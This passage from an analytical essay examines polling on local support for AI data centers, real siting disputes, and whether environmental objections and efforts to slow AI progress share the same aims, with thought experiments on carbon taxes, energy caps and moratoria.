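The Rainey Center also tested a message about water. It told voters that modern data centers "recycle water similarly to how car washes recycle water", that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and that some newer sites use gel-based cooling that needs very little water. Asked whether this changed their view of data centers, 37 percent said they were more supportive and 6 percent said less supportive, a net shift of 31 points. In March the center had reported a net shift of 20 points, with 33 percent more supportive and 13 percent less.

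The net shift of 31 points doesn't show how much overall support rose, because the center didn't ask for an overall opinion again afterward. Earlier in the same survey, 29 percent of voters had a favorable view of data centers and 48 percent an unfavorable one. In a group of 100 such voters, the 37 who became more supportive could be the 29 who already liked data centers and 8 who were unsure, in which case every opponent would still be opposed. They could also be 37 of the 48 opponents, which would transform local politics if they all switched sides. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

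The message also leaves out the many data centers that still evaporate most of the water they take in. Voters might have reacted differently if they had also heard about those sites.

Another of the Rainey Center's messages had even higher net support, at 37 points. In it, the center told voters that people had spread lies about data centers, and that data centers actually bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid and recycle their water. Some do, but many new data centers rely on the grid, and most of those with their own plants burn gas. The center concludes that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts", but its results don't establish that, because the facts it gave voters were selective.

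### What a hypothetical question can show

Polls like these are good at ranking options that people judge under the same conditions, and people clearly prefer new wind and solar to new coal plants. Global Strategy Group found a 60-point gap between the two, and both questions were about a data center in the voter's own community. The phrase "instead of fossil fuels" may have widened the gap by reminding people of the alternative, but it's unlikely to account for most of it.

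The polls are much less reliable on how many people would accept an actual data center, because small changes in wording have large effects. Blue Rose also asked whether respondents supported building AI data centers "close to where people live". Only 16 percent said yes, including in their own community. Yet 31 percent supported a data center near their community in the question that specified coal or gas. Fossil fuels can hardly have made the idea more attractive, so the difference must come mostly from the phrasing and answer choices. Mentioning a drawback changes the results too. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which opposition jumped to almost 60 percent when the question added a hypothetical $50 increase in costs.

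Pollsters who pose a hypothetical question also ask people to assume that the company will keep its promise, which many wouldn't do in real life. Blue Rose found that only 27 percent of Americans trust technology companies a lot or somewhat to develop AI responsibly. The Rainey Center asked about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which several large developers promised in March 2026 to pay the full cost of the new generation they need. It found that 15 percent of voters thought a voluntary pledge was enough, while 61 percent wanted Congress to make it law.

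Poll questions also often describe a better pledge than the one companies are offering. Someone who supports a data center that runs on wind and solar probably imagines turbines or panels supplying it, not annual matching. The Virginia question about entirely renewable power avoids this ambiguity, and its result was more modest.

Opponents in a real dispute also get to reply, but none of these questions mentioned that the solar farm might have been built anyway or that a new transmission line would cross the county. About a fifth of the voters in the April poll had heard nothing about data centers and didn't know where the nearest one was, and more than half of that group had no opinion about having one in their community. Their views could easily shift toward support after one sentence about clean power, then back after a public meeting.

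Part of the effect may come from the general appeal of clean energy. Global Strategy Group found that specifying that a data center would use clean power raised the share of voters who expected it to help or not affect the local environment from 40 to 58 percent. The share who expected it to help or not affect utility bills rose just as much, from 35 to 53 percent. Voters may believe that wind and solar are cheap, which is often true, but the effect on their bills depends on who pays for power lines and backup. If bills rose anyway, some of the support would probably disappear.

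Conditions unrelated to the environment can reduce opposition just as much. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favors AI regulation. When asked about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent said to keep it out. Opposition fell to 38 percent when the data center came with AI safety rules. That 19-point drop matches the difference in opposition between fossil and clean power in the Blue Rose poll. A clean-energy group and a group that wants AI rules each found that its own cause wins people over. Perhaps people care about both, but they may also respond well to almost any reassuring condition.

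A survey can reduce this problem by varying several features at once. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented projects whose features are assigned at random, so researchers can separate the effect of each feature. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes such an experiment in Germany. Decarbonization did affect support for data centers, which suggests that the American results aren't just an effect of one-sided questions. But Germans also strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with those of the energy source and a substantial rise in electricity prices. An American company could therefore offer clean power in Germany and still lose support because it is American.

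### What people weigh besides power and water

In November 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for a Harvard and MIT project. About 40 percent supported a data center in their area and 32 percent opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Respondents also said how they thought a data center would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, then tested which of these beliefs best predicted support.

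Quality of life mattered most in whether people supported a data center. Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices, while the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) puts it at nearly three times as important as any other factor. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them, but that gap shrank by about half after Ansolabehere accounted for their other beliefs.

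Quality of life can cover noise, traffic, pollution and the look of a place, so a company can't tell from the finding what to fix. Quality of life is also close to an overall judgment, since someone who dislikes the idea of a data center for any reason is likely to say it would make life worse. That would produce a strong correlation even if quality of life weren't the cause. The result is better evidence against focusing narrowly on bills than for any particular remedy. Clean power could still help, particularly where the alternative is gas turbines near homes.

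The University of Virginia's National Security Institute randomly assigned 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Nobody compared the facilities directly. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people liked warehouses best and landfills least, and that they would rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center. With about 200 people per facility, the margin of error in each group is roughly 7 points, so small differences in the ranking could be chance.

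Respondents expected data centers to benefit their town or city the least of the four kinds of project, but to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants. In written comments, a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15 percent of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical. Respondents also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises and harm the community to get ahead.

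The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes from these results that people who evaluate a data center are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large", whereas they judge a landfill or a warehouse on its own merits. Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, quotes one of the researchers, Maura Austin: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers." If so, cleaner power and lower water use would not address people's objections to the AI industry.

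The experiment supports part of this conclusion. Distrust of developers weakens any pledge, because people expect the company to break it. But the expectation of few local jobs and benefits is a fairly accurate judgment about the facility itself. The Harvard survey also found that people preferred warehouses to data centers, though Ansolabehere explained the pattern differently, taking the results to mean that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects.

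Opponents' stated reasons fit the Harvard explanation better. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a Gallup telephone survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, half of those who opposed a local AI data center mentioned its effect on local resources, 22 percent quality of life, 20 percent living costs and 16 percent pollution. Only 14 percent expressed negative views of AI in general. The UVA National Security Institute's own *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June and found that opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". People may give respectable reasons in place of their real ones, but they have no obvious reason to hide a dislike of AI, which is a common opinion.

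The same June survey asked people who did not support a local data center what size of one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. Among people with household incomes above $150,000, the median was $50,000. The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

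The payments would be large for a county, but they would take only 2.4 percent of the value of a 100-megawatt data center, which is worth about $10 billion to its owner in the Carnegie model. The owner would lose more than twice as much by opening a year late. If half of the survey's non-supporters accepted $10,000, support would rise from about 17 percent to nearly 60 percent. Real residents might hold out for more once they knew what the site was worth, or refuse on principle to sell their support. But the calculation suggests that some developers could afford to offer far more than they usually do.

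Money and environmental terms aren't interchangeable, though. Someone worried about a well might refuse $10,000 but accept a pipeline that brings treated wastewater to the data center. Nearly 80 percent of the people in the June survey said all five factors on the institute's list had influenced them: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to say yes to everything on a list. Still, a pledge that addresses only one factor leaves most people with other reasons to object.

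When Global Strategy Group asked voters for the most convincing reasons to support a local data center, 39 percent put jobs in their top three and 28 percent included its potential to speed up the creation of clean energy. Clean power has more influence when people consider it alone than when it competes with other benefits. Blue Rose found something similar with harms when it repeatedly showed people two concerns and asked which was worse. People picked higher utility costs 64 percent of the time when it appeared. Air pollution from fossil fuels tied for last among 11 concerns, at 51 percent.

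### Opinion since the pledges began

Opposition to data centers has grown while companies have been making these pledges. The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeated their own surveys, because differences in wording make different pollsters' results hard to compare. Embold Research found that opposition to a local data center rose from 52 percent of voters in December 2025 to 70 percent in May 2026, according to Techstrong.it's *Data Center Opposition Is Rising Quickly*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports 61 percent opposition, up 12 points since February and March. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a similar change in Pew Research Center's surveys between January and September, including in views of the environmental effects.

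The Annenberg researchers also found that Americans' broader views of AI had remained stable. This complicates the Virginia conclusion, because opposition to data centers should rise and fall with opinion of AI if people are really judging the industry. Austin's remark about channeling suggests a way to reconcile the findings, since people may have disliked AI all along and only recently found something nearby to oppose. Both explanations fit the trend, and only a survey that followed the same people over time could distinguish them.

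Rising opposition doesn't prove that the pledges failed, because it might have risen faster without them. Most people also don't know about them. Two months after developers publicly signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with the White House, only 9 percent of voters in the Rainey Center's survey had heard of the signing. A pledge that so few people know about can't change public opinion much, regardless of how people respond when pollsters explain the terms.

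Local decisions depend on which residents act, not on what the average resident would tell a pollster. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, about 40 percent said they would sign a petition against a proposed data center, while fewer than one in ten said they would do anything to support one, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town*. A company that turns mild opponents into mild supporters may improve its poll numbers and still face many objectors at the council meeting.

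### Offers in Tucson, Pine Island and Mount Pleasant

Real offers have had mixed results. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a proposed data center in Tucson, Arizona, as an example of opposition over water. The developer of the data center, called Project Blue, had offered to pay for a pipeline to supply it with treated wastewater. The project needed the city to annex its land to get access to city water, but the city council unanimously refused in August 2025. The developer then switched to a design that uses very little water for cooling and pursued the site outside the city limits, but opposition continued.

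The reclaimed-water offer does not clearly show whether such pledges win over residents, because the site would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Residents also objected to the amount of electricity the site would need and to the secrecy about who would use it, and a water pledge could not resolve either complaint. The switch to air cooling removed most of the water problem but increased the need for power, as any such switch does.

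Google's package for Pine Island, Minnesota, concentrates on power. In February 2026 the company and the utility Xcel Energy announced 1,900 megawatts of new clean resources for a data center there: 1,400 megawatts of wind, 200 of solar and 300 of batteries that can deliver power for about 100 hours. The plan comes much closer than Microsoft's five promises to meeting Stand.earth's demand for new, local, round-the-clock renewables. Google also agreed to cover the costs of serving the site. Voters worry more about bills than about pollution, so if residents came to accept the project, the clean power might not be the reason.

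The village board of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, approved a large expansion of Microsoft's site in January 2026. Microsoft uses closed-loop cooling there and supports the separate electricity rate for very large customers. But the site will rely partly on new gas plants, so clean power can't explain the approval. The state and the village had prepared the land for a huge factory that the electronics company Foxconn mostly never built, and Microsoft's arrival was expected to bring in the tax revenue the village had been counting on.

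A few miles away in Caledonia, Microsoft proposed another data center on land that would have needed rezoning from farming. The company withdrew the plan in October 2025 after residents objected. Because the company, the county and the kind of technology were the same in both cases, the land and the village's finances are more likely to explain the different outcomes than Microsoft's promises about power or water.

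## Whether protecting the environment and slowing AI are the same aim

After residents of Caledonia kept Microsoft off their farmland, the company won approval to expand a few miles away in Mount Pleasant. The residents got what they wanted, but the pace of AI probably didn't change, so anyone who had joined them in the hope of slowing AI got very little.

### The argument that the aims diverge

The argument that environmental protection and slower AI are different aims has five premises:

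1. Environmental objections to AI concern emissions, water and other physical effects.
2. Companies can reduce those effects without doing less computing.
3. Companies can afford to do so.
4. Objectors stand down once companies have done it.
5. AI slows only if computing grows more slowly or algorithms improve more slowly.

If all five premises are true, companies can satisfy their environmental critics while AI improves as fast as before. The argument has two separate conclusions. The first is that a society could have a clean environment and fast AI together, which is enough to make the aims different even if campaigners never drop their objections. The second is a political forecast that people who want slower AI will lose their environmental allies once the power is clean, and this one does depend on the premise that campaigners will drop their objections.

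Slowing AI may also do little to protect the environment. A ban on training more capable models would slow AI, but most of AI's electricity goes to running models for users, and that use could keep growing.

### What environmental groups ask for

The Sierra Club wants data centers to "grow responsibly". It asks for protection against higher bills, disclosure of environmental effects and mostly renewable power, and it supports local resistance to projects that fall short. The AI Now Institute credits the Sierra Club with the wording of a stricter rule, under which a data center would win approval only by buying additional, zero-emission renewable power that can reach it at all hours of the year. These demands do not concern what AI models can do, so a developer that trained the world's most capable model on new local wind power and batteries would meet the energy terms.

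Other groups set similar conditions. Solar United Neighbors, a group that promotes rooftop solar, puts residents' consent first in its *Data Center Policy* (2026) and then requires that the data center run entirely on new clean energy. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* points to Google as proof that companies can power data centers with new carbon-free electricity.

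Calls for a halt can be conditional too, but a company usually can't meet the condition by itself. The more than 230 groups that signed Food & Water Watch's letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), want no new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted". They don't specify the regulations, which only lawmakers could provide. In Heatmap's *The Environmental Group That Wants to Stop Data Centers*, Deanna Noel of Public Citizen, a consumer and environmental advocacy group, similarly wants states and towns to stop construction until basic protections exist, starting with a requirement that technology companies cover their own costs.

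More than 520 organizations signed a second letter in June 2026, and they don't all want the same thing. In Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a representative of Third Act, a climate group for older Americans, describes a moratorium as time "to get it right". Food & Water Watch's organizing director, Emily Wurth, instead wants people to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. A data center with clean power might satisfy Third Act, but Wurth allows that no data center may be acceptable.

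*Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's joint statement for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, combines demands for cleaner power with demands for limits on energy use. The more than 100 organizations that signed it want new data centers to run on local, additional renewable power, and they reject nuclear power as largely "a dangerous distraction". They also want governments to cap data centers' energy demand or declare moratoria, and to give schools, hospitals, homes, electric heating and electric transport priority when energy is scarce. The demand for a cap is partly conditional, because the signers write that AI infrastructure must be limited "if" it cannot grow sustainably. But they also question whether all computing needs to happen, an objection that cleaner power wouldn't resolve.

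An article in Breakthrough Journal welcomes the data center buildout, arguing that growing demand could clean up the grid, make water use more efficient and speed up new technology. It accepts that data centers may raise emissions in the short term, but it raises no environmental objection that a company would need to address.

### Whether the objections are environmental, and whether they end

These demands show that environmental objections to AI concern more than its physical effects. The 2025 letter lists lost jobs alongside water and fossil fuels, and its signers say AI causes social instability and concentrates economic power. Breakthrough Journal reports that activists from the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, entered OpenAI's lobbying offices in Washington to protest about their job prospects as well as drinking water.

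The reply is that a group can object to both AI and pollution, and only the objection to pollution is environmental. This distinction saves the premise by definition. It also fits much of what ordinary opponents say, since in surveys they mention resources far more often than AI. Masley cites a Heatmap poll in which people could write as much as they liked about why they opposed data centers, and very few gave a reason connected with the risks of advanced AI. But the distinction also weakens the forecast, because if the same people hold both objections, meeting one of them might not change what they do.

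Whether objectors drop their opposition therefore depends on who can meet their terms. A company can buy the power that the Sierra Club wants, but it cannot pass the laws that the moratorium letters demand. Solar United Neighbors' policy leaves residents free to reject even good terms from a company. Positions also vary within the Sierra Club. Its Kansas chapter worked with a coalition that called for a moratorium in September 2026, according to Sierra Club's *WEALTH Coalition Demands Data Center Moratorium Pending Adoption of Guardrails* (2026), although that halt too would end once guardrails were in place.

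Nobody has fully tested the premise, because no large developer has offered new, local, round-the-clock renewable power at all its sites. If one did, most conditional objectors might move on to other causes, or they might raise their terms. They could raise them in good faith, because a demand for new solar farms doesn't cover noise or farmland, which may become the main complaints once the power is clean. The forecast that objectors would move on is the least secure part of the argument, and it's much more plausible for the Sierra Club than for Food & Water Watch.

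### Whether cleaner computing leaves enough clean power for everyone else

Much of the evidence that AI can't be cleaned up without less computing comes from what companies are building now. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group, argues that the data center boom is entrenching fossil fuels when the climate requires phasing them out rapidly. The Sierra Club concluded in a November 2026 report that data center projects are on track to reverse 15 years of emission cuts in three years. These findings are good reasons to distrust company promises, but they don't show that companies couldn't clean up AI without reducing computing.

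A deeper objection is that even a perfectly clean data center uses land, power lines and builders that could have been used to replace fossil fuels elsewhere. In the newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias imagines a machine that prevents all cancer in America and needs 100 terawatt-hours of electricity. Everyone would want to run it, but emissions would be higher than without it, even if renewable plants supplied much of its power, because those plants could otherwise have displaced coal and gas.

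Suppose builders in a region can complete enough clean plants each year to generate 10 terawatt-hours, all of which would replace gas power. If new data centers take 4 of the 10, only 6 are left to replace gas. Since gas power emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, emissions are 1.6 million tonnes a year higher than they would have been without the data centers. If the data centers' orders lead builders to expand to 12 terawatt-hours, 8 are left to replace gas, and the extra emissions are 0.8 million tonnes. Builders would have to reach 14 terawatt-hours to avoid any increase.

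The Breakthrough article is in effect a case for 14 or more. According to the article, rapid growth in electricity demand after the Second World War led to America's first wave of nuclear plants, and growth in China and India has done the same for solar, wind and batteries. Both examples show that demand can enlarge a clean industry. But China's growth also brought the world's largest fleet of coal plants, so demand seems to favor whatever companies can build quickly. Gas is losing some of its advantage in speed. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) puts the wait for a large gas turbine at five to seven years, about twice as long as a couple of years earlier.

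The same article questions whether endless economic growth is compatible with solving the climate crisis. If it isn't, no procurement rule can make the premise true. Strict additionality partly answers this objection. A data center that takes 4 of a fixed 10 terawatt-hours would fail the test because it has not brought about any new clean power, but a company that passes can add computing without adding emissions from electricity. Emissions from making servers, and the mining behind them, are harder to avoid, which is why *Within Bounds* extends its demands to suppliers. The premise is therefore sound for electricity and cooling water, at least in principle, but unproved for everything else a data center needs.

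Yglesias suggests that this conflict explains why some environmentalists dismiss AI as a financial bubble. A state that planned in 2019 for 100 terawatt-hours of clean electricity, and built it all, would be only 83 percent clean if demand turned out to be 120. If environmentalists admitted that AI is useful, they would have to ask people to give up something valuable or accept more warming, so it's tempting for them to believe that the demand is a mistake. This is speculation about motives, and AI may be overvalued whatever environmentalists hope. But the arithmetic is right and shows why a group with a fixed target might object to any large new source of demand.

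### What "can afford it" leaves out

Few critics deny that the largest companies have the money. Noel calls them "some of the most wealthy corporations on the planet" and complains that they negotiate to pay as little as possible for power infrastructure. In the Carnegie model, hourly matching costs only about 1 percent of a data center's value.

The better objection is that companies can afford clean power, but waiting for it would hurt them far more than the price. A developer that believes its rivals won't wait has a reason to burn gas in the meantime. Supporters of the argument can reply that a rule binding every developer would remove the fear of losing ground to domestic rivals, but developers would still have to wait for clean power. Companies can therefore protect the environment without slowing down only where clean power is available by the time their computers are ready.

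### What else could slow AI

The premise that AI slows only through computing or algorithms is nearly true by definition, since these largely determine how capable a model is. But it omits training data. A court that barred developers from using copyrighted text could slow AI without affecting any power plant. The premise does cover money, because a loss of revenue slows AI by leaving developers less to spend on chips and researchers.

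Clean power and recycled water don't limit training data or make algorithms worse. They could slow AI only by limiting computing, delaying it or making it more expensive, as some environmental measures do.

### Four thought experiments

Each measure's effects are easier to separate if we imagine the measure on its own. Here, "frontier" data centers are those that train the most capable models.

| Imagined case | Environment | Pace of AI |
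|---|---|---|
| A frontier data center with no emissions or water use | No harm from power or cooling; land use and manufacturing remain | Unchanged, or faster if approval comes sooner |
| A carbon tax on data centers | Emissions fall once clean power is available | Almost unchanged |
| A fixed cap on AI's total energy while algorithms improve | Electricity use stops growing; emissions fall only if the supply gets cleaner | Slower, but far from stopped |
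| A rule that new clean supply must come first | New data centers add little fossil generation | Slower for several years, then dependent on how fast clean plants open |

The simplest test of what a person objects to is whether they would accept a clean frontier data center. Someone who worries only about the climate and water should accept it, while someone who fears advanced AI should object to it as much as to a dirty one. But the test can't show whether today's critics are sincere, because no such data center exists and a person can reasonably oppose the ones that do.

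Yglesias proposes the carbon tax because voters dislike both carbon pricing and data centers, and a tax on data centers would not appear on household bills. A tax of $50 a tonne would add $20 to a megawatt-hour of gas power, about the premium for hourly matching, so any higher tax would make clean power the cheaper choice. But suppose clean power will take a year longer to arrive than gas. A 100-megawatt data center that runs on gas for that year emits about 350,000 tonnes. At $200 a tonne it would pay $70 million, compared with the $550 million it would lose by opening a year late. The tax would have to reach nearly $1,600 a tonne before waiting became cheaper:

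$550 million ÷ 350,400 tonnes ≈ $1,570 per tonne

So a carbon tax would change what powers AI much more than how fast AI improves. It would change neither if the government accepted companies' market-based emissions figures. At $50 a tonne, Microsoft would owe about $315 million for its North American electricity in fiscal 2025 under the location-based method, but about $62,000 under the market-based method. Yglesias acknowledges that assigning emissions to a particular data center is a technical problem, but he thinks that it's solvable and that the calculation needn't be perfect.

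An energy cap works differently because it limits quantity. Suppose governments froze the electricity that developers use for training. At the historical rates, chips would still do 56 percent more computing per kilowatt-hour each year, and better algorithms would get about 2.5 times as much from the same computing:

with the cap: 1.56 × 2.5 ≈ 4 times as much effective computing each year

without the cap: 4 × 2.5 = 10 times as much

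Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, and tenfold growth is about 3.3. By this rough measure, the cap slows AI by about 40 percent. The effect could be larger, since chips and algorithms might improve more slowly than they have so far.

A cap on AI's total energy, which is closer to what the signers of *Within Bounds* want, would be looser at first, because a developer that used 20 percent of its electricity for training could raise that to 40 percent by serving its customers less. This one-time doubling would equal about six months of progress under the cap. The cap would therefore probably restrict users before it restricted the most capable models. By itself, it would also not reduce the emissions AI already causes.

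The rule that new clean supply must come first joins the two aims most closely, because it protects the climate by making data centers wait. It would slow AI most at first, when a new power project takes about 41 months longer than the data center it serves. The delay would shrink as developers learned to order power years ahead. After that, data centers could grow only as fast as clean plants opened. To keep up with the Berkeley forecast, builders would have to add the equivalent of 11 reactors the size of Crane every year until 2030. If they did, the rule would eventually slow AI very little.

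Clean power and a carbon tax can improve the environment while barely slowing AI. An energy cap and a clean-supply rule slow AI because they limit how much computing developers can do, or when they can do it.

### How New York's pause ends

The terms for lifting a moratorium are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches that announce it. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of July 14, 2026, pauses state environmental permits for New York data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order has no fixed deadline, according to *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, and news reports describe it as a one-year halt.

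The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact study. *New York State E.O. 62*, from ISOC LIVE, lists the study's subjects as energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The order doesn't make the end of the pause depend on the results, so in principle the department could find serious harm and the permits would still resume, though the state could use the findings to set new rules first.

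Those terms don't address the capability or safety of AI models. The order covers ordinary cloud computing and video streaming as well as AI, and it exempts facilities used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Applications the state had already judged complete can go ahead, and local governments can still issue their own permits. Officials are also considering a fund through which data centers would pay for grid improvements and new clean power. New York had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data center connections in May 2026. The order prepares the state to approve some of them on better terms, and any slowing of AI would be a side effect.

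New York's legislature had passed its own bill on June 4. It would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill was still on its way to Hochul in early December, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. Many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign it, so winning a pause has not ended their campaign.

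An earlier pause did end on agreed terms. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections until July 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*. It resumed after state regulators approved a special rate that makes data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve. The rate protected other customers from the cost of unused power lines and allowed construction to continue.

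### How the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez halt would end

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a national moratorium in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. Congress has passed neither. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until new laws ensure eight things:

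- federal approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers
- a share for the public in the wealth that AI companies generate
- no increase in consumers' utility bills
- no worsening of climate change or harm to the environment
- power for affected communities to approve or reject each data center
- no government subsidies
- union jobs with strong labor standards

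One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Only one of the eight terms is directly environmental, so an industry that ran entirely on clean power and used no water would still face the moratorium. When Sen. Bernie Sanders first endorsed a moratorium, he spoke about jobs and children's development and didn't mention the climate, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, describes the bill as a way to slow the development of AI so that democracy can catch up.

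The ban on upgrading could make the halt stricter than the hypothetical energy cap. If it covers replacing old chips with new ones, computing would barely grow and only algorithms would improve. Operators also could not install more efficient equipment, so data centers might use more electricity per task than necessary. A measure that slows AI can thus give up some environmental gains, although halting construction would almost certainly save more energy than it wasted.

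Even this bill wouldn't slow AI permanently. It would require companies to get approval before releasing a product, but not before training a model, and it would set no limit on capability or the amount of computing. Once Congress passed the required laws, developers could build as fast as those laws allowed. People who want time to regulate AI could accept that, but a lasting limit on capability would require another law.

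### Whether the motive matters

Masley, who thinks AI could be extremely dangerous, expects most restrictions to fall on the use of AI and spare frontier training, and therefore concludes that the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety. One reason is that a politician who bans data centers can look tougher on AI companies than one who regulates their models, and voters may then feel that somebody has dealt with AI. Masley also fears that misleading claims about water encourage people to see AI as useless, which makes them less likely to take its risks seriously. And pressure to scatter computing among smaller buildings, or to move it abroad, would make frontier training harder for governments to find and oversee.

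These effects are plausible, but Masley offers little evidence for them and describes the whole argument as speculative. Public attention might have the opposite effect. Someone who attends a council meeting about a well may become interested in AI, and Masley acknowledges that the backlash is an opportunity to invite more people to think seriously about the subject.

The opposing view is that delay and cost restrain AI whatever the motive. A data center without power can't train models, whether a judge stopped it to protect a river or to prevent a catastrophe. Training and use also compete for the same chips, electricity and money, so a shortage that first affects customers can eventually reduce the training budget. Sanders's bill relies on this reasoning, since it would slow AI by stopping data center construction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce the risk of human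 extinction, signed *Within Bounds*, although the statement argues for limits on environmental grounds.

Local bans have so far mostly supported Masley's argument, but disputes have begun to reach sites that matter for frontier training. In November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, urged Cochise County to postpone any decision about Colossus 3, a data center planned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, citing its demand for power. The county's board rejected the request, Heatmap reports. In Louisiana, the Sierra Club has asked regulators to reject seven additional gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus. The Sierra Club wants data centers to grow responsibly, but if it wins and Meta can't find other power in time, it will have delayed one of the largest AI projects in the country.

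Masley also concedes that a national moratorium with strict export controls could prove the argument wrong. The Sanders bill includes both, and would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, which today means nearly every country. Developers would have nowhere else to build at the same scale, so they would find it much harder to protect their training by moving data centers.

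The motive behind a restraint matters most for how long it lasts. If Louisiana's regulators rejected the gas plants and Meta replaced them with new wind, solar and batteries, the Sierra Club would have what it asked for and little reason to keep delaying Hyperion. Someone who opposed the campus to slow AI would have gained only a delay of the months Meta spent finding cleaner power.
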